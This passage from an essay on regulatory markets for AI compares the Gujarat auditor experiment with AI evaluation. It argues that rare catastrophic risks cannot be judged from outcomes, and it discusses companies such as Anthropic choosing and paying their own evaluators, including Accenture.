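The Gujarat result supports both sides. Auditors were normally lenient when companies chose them, but a government could largely prevent this by changing who chose and paid the auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice lax regulators, and in Gujarat someone could detect lax auditing by measuring the same chimney again.

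For the worst risks from AI, the government could not judge regulators by measuring results, as it can with emissions from a chimney. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator lets the chance rise to 1 in 100. Over ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the lax one a 90% chance, so their records would probably look the same. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, but Cotra complains that nobody yet knows which methods are good. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' inconsistent methods also make their results hard to compare.

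Regulatory markets would probably work better for frequent and measurable harms, such as wrong medical advice or leaks of private data, because a government could compare regulators on these every year. For rare disasters, a regulator's licence would be only as reliable as the government's own ability to inspect, so the government would have to hire some of the experts that the scheme was meant to leave in the private sector.

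The present arrangement resembles a regulatory market without the government. AI companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic, for example, is paying the consultancy Accenture, whose main business includes helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better.

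EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, what governments could do to help, including who should pay the evaluators and how to keep them independent. Paying evaluators from a common fund would copy part of the Gujarat remedy. But companies could still pick the evaluators they find easiest to work with, so someone else would also have to assign them.
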